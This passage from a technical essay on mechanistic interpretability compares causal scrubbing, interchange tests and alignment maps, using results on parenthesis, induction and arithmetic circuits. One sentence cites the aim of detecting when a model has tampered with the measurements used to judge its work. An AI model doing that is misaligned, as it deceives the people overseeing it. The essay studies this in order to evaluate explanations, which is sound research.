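| 12 | 0.0000007 | 0.0002 |
| 18 | 0.000001 | 0.016 |
| 24 | 0.0000014 | 1.0 |

After 24 steps, the local errors sum to 24 × 2⁻²⁴, less than two millionths, but the end-to-end error is about 1, as large as the numbers themselves. If the interchange test counts outputs within 0.01 as equal, H passes for 17 steps and fails from the 18th on.

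Jenner expects causal scrubbing to reject H completely as well, provided D contains many starting positions that differ only beyond the 32-bit digits. These positions are equal in H, so scrubbing can swap them, and the tiny differences grow until the output is unrelated to the label. If D has no such positions, as is often the case with continuous quantities, there is nothing to swap and H gets a perfect score.

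The end-to-end verdict is the right one for predicting the pendulum position that this network outputs after 24 steps, or the long-run effects of editing an early activation, because H is useless for both. But the local verdict is more informative about what the network computes. H correctly describes the network as simulating a double pendulum, and it gives the right equations for every step. Rejecting H as completely wrong would treat it as no better than an explanation that the network looks up its answers in a table.

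In the *Research agenda*, Jenner expected most useful abstractions to be "leaky", meaning only approximately consistent, and proposed that each abstract step give a probability distribution over next states. Stating the pendulum explanation this way would be more honest, because H would predict a narrow range of positions after a few steps and a very wide one after 24.

Adding up local errors can also overstate the end-to-end error. If each step halved the error carried over from earlier steps, the end-to-end error would never exceed 2 × 2⁻²⁴, however long the simulation ran, while the sum of local errors would keep growing. LCA's total gives every error the same weight, whether later steps amplify it or eliminate it.

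## A parenthesis checker and induction heads: a strict test on trained networks

Explanations of trained networks seldom get a perfect score, so researchers have to interpret partial scores. Redwood Research had to do this in 2022, when it applied causal scrubbing to two small transformers. Nobody had designed the transformers' mechanisms, so the researchers had no known correct explanations to compare theirs with and could judge them only by their scores.

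### The parenthesis checker

The first network has three layers with two attention heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like (()), or unbalanced, like )(. It is 99.99% accurate on the study's random strings, 26% of which are balanced.

One way to do the task is to read the string from right to left, adding 1 to a count at each closing parenthesis and subtracting 1 at each opening one. The string balances if the count ends at zero and never falls below zero on the way. The researchers thought the network did nearly this, with different heads making the two checks. They numbered layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. Their explanation makes three claims:

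1. Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that the count never falls below zero.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use only what the network holds at the first parenthesis. Head 0.0 supplies the proportion of opening parentheses there, and the token itself shows whether the string starts correctly.
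3. Head 2.1 collects a separate result from every position, which says whether the count is below zero at that point.

| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls because each added claim permits more swaps. Under claim 1 alone, a scrubbed run combines activations from four strings, one for each of the three heads and one for everything else. With all three claims, it combines up to 51. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use four strings each, head 2.1 uses 42 (one per position, including the markers at the ends), and everything else uses one.

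Head 2.1 is especially sensitive to this because a sign of failure at any position makes it signal "unbalanced". Suppose that at each position, 1% of the permitted replacements carry a false alarm. With 40 independent draws, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. A claim that is almost right at every position can therefore spoil a third of the runs. The first version of claim 3 recovered only 77%, and nearly all the damage was on balanced strings. A revised version, which accounted for head 0.0 paying some attention to the earlier part of the string as well as the later part, recovered 84%.

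The errors of the separate claims are roughly additive. Claims 1 and 2 give a loss of 0.53, and claims 1 and 3 give 0.68. These sum to 1.21, almost exactly the loss with all three claims.

But a more specific explanation doesn't always score lower. In one variant of claim 3, the researchers drew the output of the second attention layer at random for each position, and the score rose from 77% to 81%. They didn't think the higher score was justified, and took it as a reason to have an adversary check explanations.

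Two other results show that a high score can be weak evidence for a claim. An early version of claim 1 left out the check on the first parenthesis and still recovered 88%, so the score alone would not have exposed the omission. The researchers also tested claim 2 with the output of head 0.0 taken from a random string, which removes the information the claim is mostly about. That still recovered 84%, compared with 88% for the real claim.

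### Induction heads

The second network was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. It had learned induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, the name "Dursley" consists of three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". If a story mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley".

An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position and copies a value from where they match. In the simple account of induction, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head in the next layer uses these marks as keys. Suppose "urs" is followed by "ley" and later appears again. At the second "urs", the induction head's query is "urs". This matches the key at the first "ley", because "urs" came just before it, and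 the head copies "ley" to the output. The induction head's queries and values should therefore depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and its keys only on the first-layer head.

The percentages in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* have a different zero point from those for the parenthesis checker. Here 0% is a loss of 0.213, which the model gets when the two induction heads run on an unrelated text. The original model's loss is 0.160, so each percentage is a share of the 0.053 difference between the two losses.

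The simple account recovered 35%. Redwood's researchers then revised it in steps, testing the queries, keys and values separately and together:

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average attention of all first-layer heads added | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens added for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
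| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of these heads simplified, the fourth restricted again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Unusual cases of the fourth head added | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first addition accounts for the way first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads rely on the changed version. The second addition lets the induction heads match longer patterns, so that a repeat of "D" and "urs" is a stronger match than a repeat of "urs" alone.

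Three heads in the first layer attend to every copy of the current token. Leaving them intact, along with the head that marks the previous token, brought the score to 91%, but this explains little about what they do. The researchers then replaced the three with a rule. All copies of a token are identical inputs to the first layer, so attending to any of them should have the same effect as attending to the current one. When the researchers scrubbed whatever this rule didn't predict, the score was 86%, the figure Redwood gives in its main post. A final version, which recovered 89%, added cases where the previous-token head doesn't simply attend to the previous token, for instance after "a" or "an" and around quotation marks.

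In every row, the product of the three separate scores is within two percentage points of the joint score. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. No theorem guarantees this pattern, but when it holds, small errors build up fast. Three parts that each recovered 90% would together recover about 73%.

The higher score for induction, 86% against 72% for parentheses, doesn't show that the researchers understood induction better, because the induction explanation was less specific and its test was less strict. Their H for induction is a copy of the network without the arrows they considered unimportant, and each node stands for its whole activation. It therefore specifies which paths matter but hardly anything about what the nodes compute, whereas the parenthesis explanation specifies what each part computes. Each scrubbed run mixes only two texts for induction, but up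 to 51 strings for parentheses. The induction study also scored only predictions after tokens where repeating an earlier pattern often helps, and the researchers note that the scores are lower over all tokens.

### What a partial score means

A network that always gave the parenthesis strings a 26% chance of balancing would have a loss of 0.573. A Redwood researcher pointed out in a comment that this is less than half the full explanation's loss of 1.22. If the 0% baseline were this constant guess instead of shuffled labels, claim 1 would recover 48% of the loss and all three claims together would recover −113%.

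The scrubbed network is still right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because it is very confident when it is wrong. The Redwood researcher expected that adjusting its confidence would make it much better than the constant guess. One sceptic replied that nobody else would care about results worse than a constant guess without a very thorough justification.

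When the method came out, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, liked its rigour but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit. The simple account of induction is an example of what he might have had in mind. It identifies the right heads and roughly how they work together, yet it recovers only 35%. (Some authors of the original work on induction heads had guessed a number in that range, so they apparently didn't think their account was complete.)

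A few months later, one of the Redwood authors wrote that his biggest regret about the work was having thought he knew how to interpret the numbers. He gave scores of about 20% for induction and 50% for parentheses, lower than the published scores of 35% to 89% and 72% to 93%, and didn't specify which versions of the explanations he meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. With scores this low, he thought the explanations could plausibly be either good enough for AI safety work or practically worthless.

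He suggested searching for explanations that score well, but judging the project by whether those explanations help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Developers of language models similarly train a model to predict text but judge it by how useful its answers are.

Buck Shlegeris was more critical in his later review of the method. He still considered scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and he didn't expect anybody to. If he is right, it matters little how researchers measure faithfulness. He wanted researchers who work with model internals to compare their methods on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge its work.

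One respondent listed the modular arithmetic networks as a success, along with two researchers' use of scrubbing-style tests to confirm their solutions to a set of public interpretability challenges. But these were all toy or very small models, so they don't contradict Shlegeris. The respondent agreed that explanations usually turn out to be unfaithful when tested with scrubbing, and thought this was part of the reason so few people use it.

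In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt described unpublished work that makes the low scores less surprising. Greenblatt had tried to explain how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He found many small heuristics, with corrections and further corrections on top, and no short way to write them down. If strengthening one of these signals changes the output, the experiment has identified part of the mechanism. Greenblatt argues that it's easy to mistake that part for the whole because papers often don't report what fraction of the effect it accounts for.

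This seems to me the best defence of partial scores, even ones that are hard to interpret.

 A result of 35% at least tells readers that most of the effect lies elsewhere.

### Explaining fewer inputs more accurately

Partial success on the interchange test is ambiguous in the same way. If 70% of swaps succeed, the explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by letting an explanation apply to only some of the inputs.

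They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Each candidate explanation has one intermediate step, a partial sum such as X + Y, and then adds the remaining number. For each layer, they searched for a group of directions in the activations that behaves like this step when its values are swapped between inputs. Up to layer 4, the model holds the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it has the complete sum. Between these layers, X + Y does better than the other two partial sums, but none has a perfect IIA.

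The explanation that the intermediate step is X + Y + Z is perfect at every layer, but it is empty because it amounts only to the claim that the network computes the answer. Pîslar and colleagues use it for inputs they can't explain otherwise. They define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs explained without it.

To combine several explanations, the method first runs every swap between every pair of inputs. For each explanation, it then builds a group of inputs, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often and adding more as long as IIA within the group stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to the corresponding explanation and continues the search with the remaining inputs.

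The gain is clearest in a second task, where the model evaluates short logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. With a required IIA of 100%, single explanations covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. With a required IIA of 80%, every explanation, single or combined, covered all inputs. A paper could therefore describe the same network as fully explained or half explained, depending on the IIA it required.

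A perfect IIA means less here than usual, because the algorithm picks the inputs for which the swaps work. The score also counts only swaps within a group, so it doesn't measure what happens when an activation moves between inputs that supposedly use different mechanisms. And the algorithm returns lists of inputs, which don't show which mechanism the network will use on an unlisted input unless somebody finds a rule behind them.

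### How certain a sampled score is

Pîslar and colleagues could run every swap because their tasks were tiny. Researchers usually run a sample of swaps, look at the score and decide whether to continue. This makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable, because someone who checks often enough can stop when the score happens to be favorable by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often researchers check.

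If we fix the number of swaps n in advance, a standard bound says that, with probability 1 − δ, the sampled score is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 5,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 0.019. To allow for checking after every swap, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong is at most δ. The margin at 5,000 swaps grows to 0.046.

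A second method usually needs far fewer swaps. It tests each possible value of the true score with an imaginary gambler, who bets against the value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. Against a correct value, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting capital, so any value against which the gambler reaches that amount can be ruled out. When the results vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values, which cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

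Asiaee tried both methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were smaller networks that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer, so they were simpler than the original, but a person still could not read them. In each test, every remaining unit took its value from another image with probability p.

The choice of p mattered more than anything else. At p = 0.1, the best of the smaller networks agreed with the original in 99% of tests, and Asiaee could certify an IIA of at least 90% after 64 samples with the betting method and 1,141 with the simpler one. At p = 0.5, the same network agreed in only 69% of tests, and none of the explanations came near 90%. Both figures are correct for their own distributions of swaps, but readers can't determine which distribution is relevant from a narrow interval around either figure.

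Asiaee acknowledges this limit. The guarantee covers the estimate of a score, and it leaves open whether the score measures the right thing.

### One circuit under several tests

Asiaee's other experiment, on how GPT-2 Small names the person who receives an object, shows that two scores for the same parts can differ widely. It runs the model on an altered prompt, then restores the activations of selected heads from the normal prompt. Restoring only the three name movers recovered 96% of the model's preference for the right name, but removing them reduced that preference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. The 96% partly reflects earlier heads' computation, since the restored activations already contain the result of finding the right name.

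For this reason, many papers report at least two scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness by removing everything outside the circuit and completeness by removing the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, where 0 means that none of the behaviour remains.

The activations researchers substitute can matter as much as the parts they remove. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes their circuits smaller and easier to read. Early experiments replaced activations with those from a paired prompt. This made good scores much easier to get than using averages did, but the circuits were unsatisfying. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the swap never disturbed the part of the model that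 copies the name, and a circuit could omit that part without penalty. The final method uses averages, and the paper leaves full causal scrubbing to future work.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measures how often such choices lead researchers to the wrong circuit. It compares pairs of circuits of the same size and counts how often the one with the higher faithfulness score does worse on held-out behaviour. On a year-completion task, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and in 53.4%, slightly worse than chance, when they were zeros.

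Zeros did better than averages, however, in comparisons between a reference circuit and a candidate on the name task. The worse circuit got the better score in 3.9% of cases with zeros and 33.9% with averages. Activations from other prompts, which causal scrubbing also uses, still produced over a thousand reversals in which the better-scoring circuit was at least five percentage points worse.

The choice of replacement sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that is given sums whose answers are one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and continues the pattern. Removing one set of heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or activations chosen for each prompt. This is strong evidence that the model needs these heads to add the extra one. But all three versions test that same claim, and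 none checks what the heads compute.

Comparing a circuit with random ones can also help to interpret its score. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of equally many edges, and every circuit scored better than all of its random sets. This shows that not just any set of that size would have done as well, but it is an easy test to pass. The parenthesis study used a harder one, which randomized only head 0.0 and kept the rest of claim 2, and the margin was just four percentage points.

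## An untrained language model that passes: how freely values may be translated

Locally consistent abstraction accepts an explanation if at least one choice of value maps makes its steps consistent, so its strictness depends on which maps researchers allow. The same is now true of the interchange test, because researchers rarely expect a whole node to carry a single step of H. They search for the part of the node's activation that does, using translations that can be simple or very complicated. If they allow any translation, an explanation of how a language model performs a task can get a perfect score on a model with random weights.

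### Reading and writing a value

A value map can produce a feature that the network never computes, such as evenness in the earlier example where A held z1 − 3. If an activation preserves the whole input, a value map can produce any feature of that input. Suppose a node in the toy case holds the number z1 + 10·z2 + 100·z3. Each input then gives a different number, and (5, 6, 7) gives 765. The 1,000 inputs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different yes-or-no features, and a value map can produce each one by listing the activations that count as True.

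Such a table only reads a value, but the interchange test also requires writing one, because the output has to respond correctly when the feature changes.

The standard method for this is distributed alignment search. As Grant and colleagues describe it, the method learns an invertible function, the alignment map, which recodes an activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for the step of H. To swap the step, researchers recode the base and source activations, replace the step's coordinates in the base with those from the source, undo the recoding and run the rest of the network.

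For example, suppose a layer has two units and the map recodes them as their sum and difference, with the sum standing for the step. The base (1, 3) has sum 4 and difference −2, and the source (6, 2) has sum 8. The swap replaces the base's sum with 8 and keeps its difference of −2, so the network continues from (3, 5). Training adjusts only the map, not the network's weights, until the outputs after swaps match those of H.

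The simplest alignment map is the identity, with which the test swaps the values of individual neurons. A rotation lets a step lie along any direction in activation space. A general linear map can also stretch that space, and a non-linear map can bend it. Each class includes the ones before it, so allowing a larger class never makes the same test stricter.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

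1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation in that layer makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each step gets its own neuron, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
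5. The network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary runs.

The paper proves that even transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition, if rounding is ignored. The theorem covers swaps of activations that come from inputs or from earlier swaps, but not writing in arbitrary values. It guarantees that the intermediate steps match as well as the output, so comparing more nodes wouldn't make an untrained model fail. Fixing the translation at the input and the output wouldn't either, because the theorem already does that.

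A network with four possible inputs shows how the proof works. The input z is 1, 2, 3 or 4, a layer holds the two units (z, 0), and the network outputs True if the first unit is above 2.5. In the explanation H, E′ checks whether z is even. H outputs True if exactly one of two conditions holds: E′ is True, or z is 2 or 3. H gives the right answer on all four inputs, although the network never checks whether z is even.

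We first recode (z, 0) as (z, z), so that each coordinate preserves the whole input. The first coordinate stands for E′, and its value map translates 2 and 4 as True. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 1). No input produces this pair, so we are free to choose the activation it stands for. In H, E′ is now True and z is still 1, so the answer should be True. We therefore let (4, 1) stand for the activation (3, 41), for which the network's answer is True.

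The other combinations work the same way. If the source is s and the base is b, the pair (s, b) stands for (3, 10s + b) when H answers True and for (2, 10s + b) when H answers False. The network ignores the second unit, which only keeps the activations distinct so that the map stays invertible. All 16 pairs of base and source now give the answer H predicts, so IIA is 100%, but this is because we built H's answers into the map.

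The general proof does this layer by layer. Because the set of activations is countable, there are enough real numbers for every coordinate to identify the input by itself. The third condition and the continuity of the network together ensure that each answer has infinitely many activations.

No linear map can make this explanation pass. With a linear map, the first unit moves steadily in one direction as the source goes from 1 to 2 to 3. On base 1, H requires the answers False, True and False, so the unit would have to rise above 2.5 and then come back down.

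Causal scrubbing uses no value maps, but it lets researchers rewrite the graph, which has the same effect. Recoding an activation and then undoing the recoding leaves every output unchanged, so Redwood Research's rules allow it. If the nodes of L are the new coordinates, the explanation with E′ passes causal scrubbing too.

### Maps for untrained networks

The theorem only establishes that a map exists. To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network, one that can also be run backwards, as the non-linear map.

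The first task was the earlier comparison of two pairs, with vectors in place of shapes. The network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. With non-linear maps, the explanation that the network checks each pair separately had nearly perfect IIA in every layer. With linear maps, its IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so a researcher might conclude that the network makes the two checks early and then loses their results. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

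Some maps that should exist were too hard to learn. For another explanation, that the network copies the first vector, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, about as good as guessing. Trained on 1.28 million swaps, the non-linear map got at most 55% of them right. Trained on only 1,000, it got more than 99% right, so it could apparently memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one.

The second task was to name the person who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should answer "Juana". The explanation has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. The explanation then outputs the other person's name. Of the four Pythia language models tested, which have 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learn the task.

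Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Simpler non-linear maps became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed its ability to do the task.

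An untrained model doesn't meet the theorem's fifth condition, since its ordinary answers are wrong. It can still score almost perfectly because the map controls the output whenever base and source differ, and random pairs are rarely identical. When they are identical, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its own wrong answer. Checking the model's outputs without any swaps would therefore reject this explanation. The same check would not reject the explanation with E′, because the four-input network gives all the right answers by another method.

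### Too strict or too permissive

One response is to allow only linear maps, but this can reject a true explanation if the network stores a step non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its length encodes the symbol's position. Swapping one coordinate of such a vector generally changes both direction and length, so a linear map can't change the symbol without changing its position. They also say that nobody had yet found a step with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. If that remains true, allowing only linear maps will reject fewer true explanations in practice than the small networks suggest.

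Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume something about how networks store information, which a causal test was supposed to help find out. Without that assumption, they have no principled limit on how complex the maps can be. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear maps because of their language model results, but couldn't justify this formally. The IIA of their linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task.

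Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to predict a feature from another network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and penalising its complexity, but researchers never agreed on one.

A search may also fail to find a map that exists. In one of five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the non-linear search found no good map even though the model had learned the task. The paper attributes this to poor training of the map.

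### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also make false explanations pass. A parasite feature combines two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output.

Their first example is a false explanation of English grammar, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. The example uses a hypothetical language model that is normal except for one extra neuron, g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" and has no connections to later layers. Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1.

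Now suppose the alignment map recodes (g, n) as (g, n − g), with the first coordinate standing for the step "the subject is feminine". For "man", the coordinates are −1 and 0. Replacing the first with its value for "woman" changes them to 1 and 0. We undo the recoding by adding the two coordinates, which gives n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap appears to show that gender controls the verb, although no part of the model uses g.

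A rotation can't do this here because it can raise n by at most 1, to 0, whereas the linear map raises it by 2. But the paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, so they aren't safe in general.

The toy map also fails when the base and source are both "woman". The swap changes nothing, so the verb stays singular, but the explanation predicts a plural. A test that uses only pairs of different genders would not detect this failure.

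The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make gender appear to control the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, it revealed a feature for carrying the one in two-digit addition, which rotations alone had not. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the feature's value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

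A model that adds might plausibly compute a carry, so a high score alone wouldn't have made anyone suspicious. To check the result, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. The inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other diagonal. When the researchers removed the two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.

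Removal alone would be weak evidence, because a backup circuit could have taken over. The position of the inputs is more convincing, because if the model used this feature to carry, ordinary inputs with and without a carry should already differ along the direction that changes the answer.

### Maps that nobody can compute

The earlier example of an encrypted activation showed that a correct value map can exist but be too hard to find. Jenner and colleagues base the example on a one-way permutation, which rearranges a set of values in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

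A small version takes powers of 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 11. For x from 1 to 10, the results are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Each number appears once, so anyone can recover x from this list. If a suitable thousand-digit prime replaces 11, a computer can still calculate the result quickly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover x in a reasonable time.

Suppose a node in L holds the result and the matching step of H is x itself. LCA accepts the step by definition, since every activation corresponds to exactly one x. In practice, a search will never find the map from activations to x, so the researcher will reject the explanation. The interchange test avoids this problem if it swaps the whole node, because it then needs no explicit map.

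It isn't obvious that LCA should accept this step. If recovering x is infeasible for us, it is also infeasible for the later layers, so they can't be using x as H describes unless they receive it by another route. This is a reason to limit the computation a value map may use, even when a map that uses more would be correct. It also gives some support to linear maps, since a later layer can easily compute whatever a linear map can extract.

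### When a system implements a computation

Philosophers debated this long before interpretability researchers did. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. David Chalmers and others replied that the causal relations between the object's parts must also match those in the program.

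Geiger, Harding and Icard read the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of the triviality objection, because its mappings do respect cause and effect. But they also see value in the proof, which shows how to control a network in the algorithm's terms. On one influential account, explaining a system means finding what to change in order to control it. They are therefore inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

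In the four-input network, however, this control comes from the alignment map. We could use the same method to control the network through any other invented step, so we learn very little from our success about how the network computes its answers.

The paper's own example also makes its conclusion harder to accept. One circuit checks whether the first two of four inputs are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and compares the results. A second circuit makes only the first check, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. We can still tell from the second circuit whether the last two inputs are equal, because they are equal exactly when the first check and the final answer agree. But to set the first check to "equal" and get the right effect, we would have to replace the function that computes the final answer with one that looks only at the last two inputs. That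 amounts to rewiring the circuit, and many people would deny that the second circuit implements the same algorithm as the first.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think it would be hard to demand more of an explanation that covers only one precisely defined behaviour. Usually, though, researchers have seen a small sample of what a model does and want to know what it will do on other inputs. The translation then has to work on inputs that weren't used to find it, which is more likely if it relies on how the network itself stores information. On this view, the right restriction depends on the kind of system and may differ between brains and artificial networks.

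### Testing a map on inputs it has not seen

Researchers normally calculate IIA on swaps that weren't used in training. This alone didn't expose the untrained language models, because their test sentences were new but contained names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the results for the 410-million-parameter model changed:

| Model | Non-linear map, familiar names | Non-linear map, new names |
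|---|---|---|
| Untrained | near-perfect IIA | low IIA |
| Fully trained | near-perfect IIA | perfect IIA |

The linear map also did reasonably well on new names in the trained model. A powerful map can therefore be acceptable if the test inputs differ from the training inputs in the right way, but the researcher has to know which difference matters.

A low score on new inputs can be hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for a rotation that exchanges the carry in four-digit arithmetic. On 64 new pairs of problems, the swap produced the right answer once in one version of the model and eight times in another. The scores were similarly low on the pairs used to choose the rotation, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so poor generalisation alone doesn't explain the result. The carry could be stored non-linearly or in a different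 place, or the model might not use one.

When a simple map fails, a researcher can allow a more complex map or, as Pîslar and colleagues did, limit the explanation to some of the inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) allows a rotation to use only one direction for each yes-or-no step. It then links two inputs if swaps between them succeed both ways, and looks for groups in which nearly all the inputs are linked to one another.

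*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each step, because an invertible recoding can preserve the agreement but mix up the parts. The paper therefore requires constructive abstraction, which gives each step of H its own cluster of variables.

Testing on new inputs is least helpful for detecting parasite features. The maps in *Parasite Features* did well on held-out test sets because both directions exist in the model and work the same way on new inputs. Only the connection between them is false, and the map supplies that connection for every input.

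## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

People want explanations of a network mainly to predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. However, all the tests use inputs from the distribution D, and two explanations can make the same predictions everywhere on D but different ones on inputs outside it.

### Explanations that differ only outside D

Scheurer and colleagues built a small network that takes two numbers a and b, each from 1 to 9, and outputs True if 1/a is less than 1/b. They tested the explanation that it outputs True if a is greater than b. For positive numbers these conditions are equivalent, and the explanation had a scrubbed loss of 0. But if a = −1 and b = 2, the reciprocals are −1 and 0.5, so the network outputs True and the explanation predicts False.

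A stricter test doesn't help here. Suppose the network has a node for each reciprocal, and the matching steps of H hold the numbers themselves. The value map must translate 1 as 1, 1/2 as 2, and so on up to 1/9 as 9. We can choose the other translations, so let the translation always fall as the activation rises. One activation is then smaller than another exactly when its translation is larger, so H matches the network whatever we write into the two nodes. The explanation therefore passes even full causal abstraction, as long as the inputs themselves stay between 1 and 9. The match fails on the input −1, because the node holds −1, which the map translates as a number above 9, while the step in H holds −1.

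An explanation that states the reciprocals as explicit steps also passes, and of the two explanations only this one is right about −1, but the results on D give no reason to prefer it. Scheurer and colleagues warn that an explanation can reassure us only as much as the worst mechanism compatible with it would.

Ordinary data causes the same problem when two features always occur together. Suppose every film review in D is positive and every restaurant review is negative. A node that is active on the film reviews may track sentiment or topic, and only an input such as a negative film review would show which. If the network has a separate node for each feature, swapping one node at a time can reveal which node the output depends on. But both nodes are active on the same reviews, so the swaps can't reveal which one tracks sentiment.

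In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that the evidence in such cases narrows the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a term from causal inference for a set that no available experiment can tell apart. They apply the same standard to interventions. If overwriting an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests, this supports a claim about the prompts in the experiment, but doesn't show that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Researchers could shrink the equivalence class by adding inputs that break a correlation, but they would first have to suspect that correlation.

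### When a rejection on D is a useful warning

Erik Jenner hopes that stricter tests lead to explanations that generalise better, but he considers this benefit very poorly understood. If the goal is to edit activations, he sees a strong case for testing the effects of interventions, because the tests then check what the researcher plans to do. He finds it far from obvious why any one of these tests should be the right one for predicting behaviour on new inputs.

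The earlier network with M and N, which needs both of its checks of z1 to succeed, illustrates his distinction. The interchange test rejects H, the explanation that one check is enough, because a swap can make M and N disagree. No input can make them disagree, so H predicts the output correctly on every input, inside D or outside it.

Suppose instead that N checks z2, H describes it that way, and z1 equals z2 on every input in D. The interchange test rejects H for the same reason as before. This time the rejection is a useful warning, because M succeeds and N fails on the new input (5, 1). Causal scrubbing accepts H in both cases because it keeps the two checks in agreement.

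| Network | Explanation | Interchange test on D | Causal scrubbing on D | Prediction on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares 1/a with 1/b | Compares a with b | accepts | accepts | wrong for (−1, 2) |
| Needs two checks of z1 | One check is enough | rejects | accepts | always right |
| Needs a check of z1 and one of z2, equal on D | One check is enough | rejects | accepts | wrong for (5, 1) |

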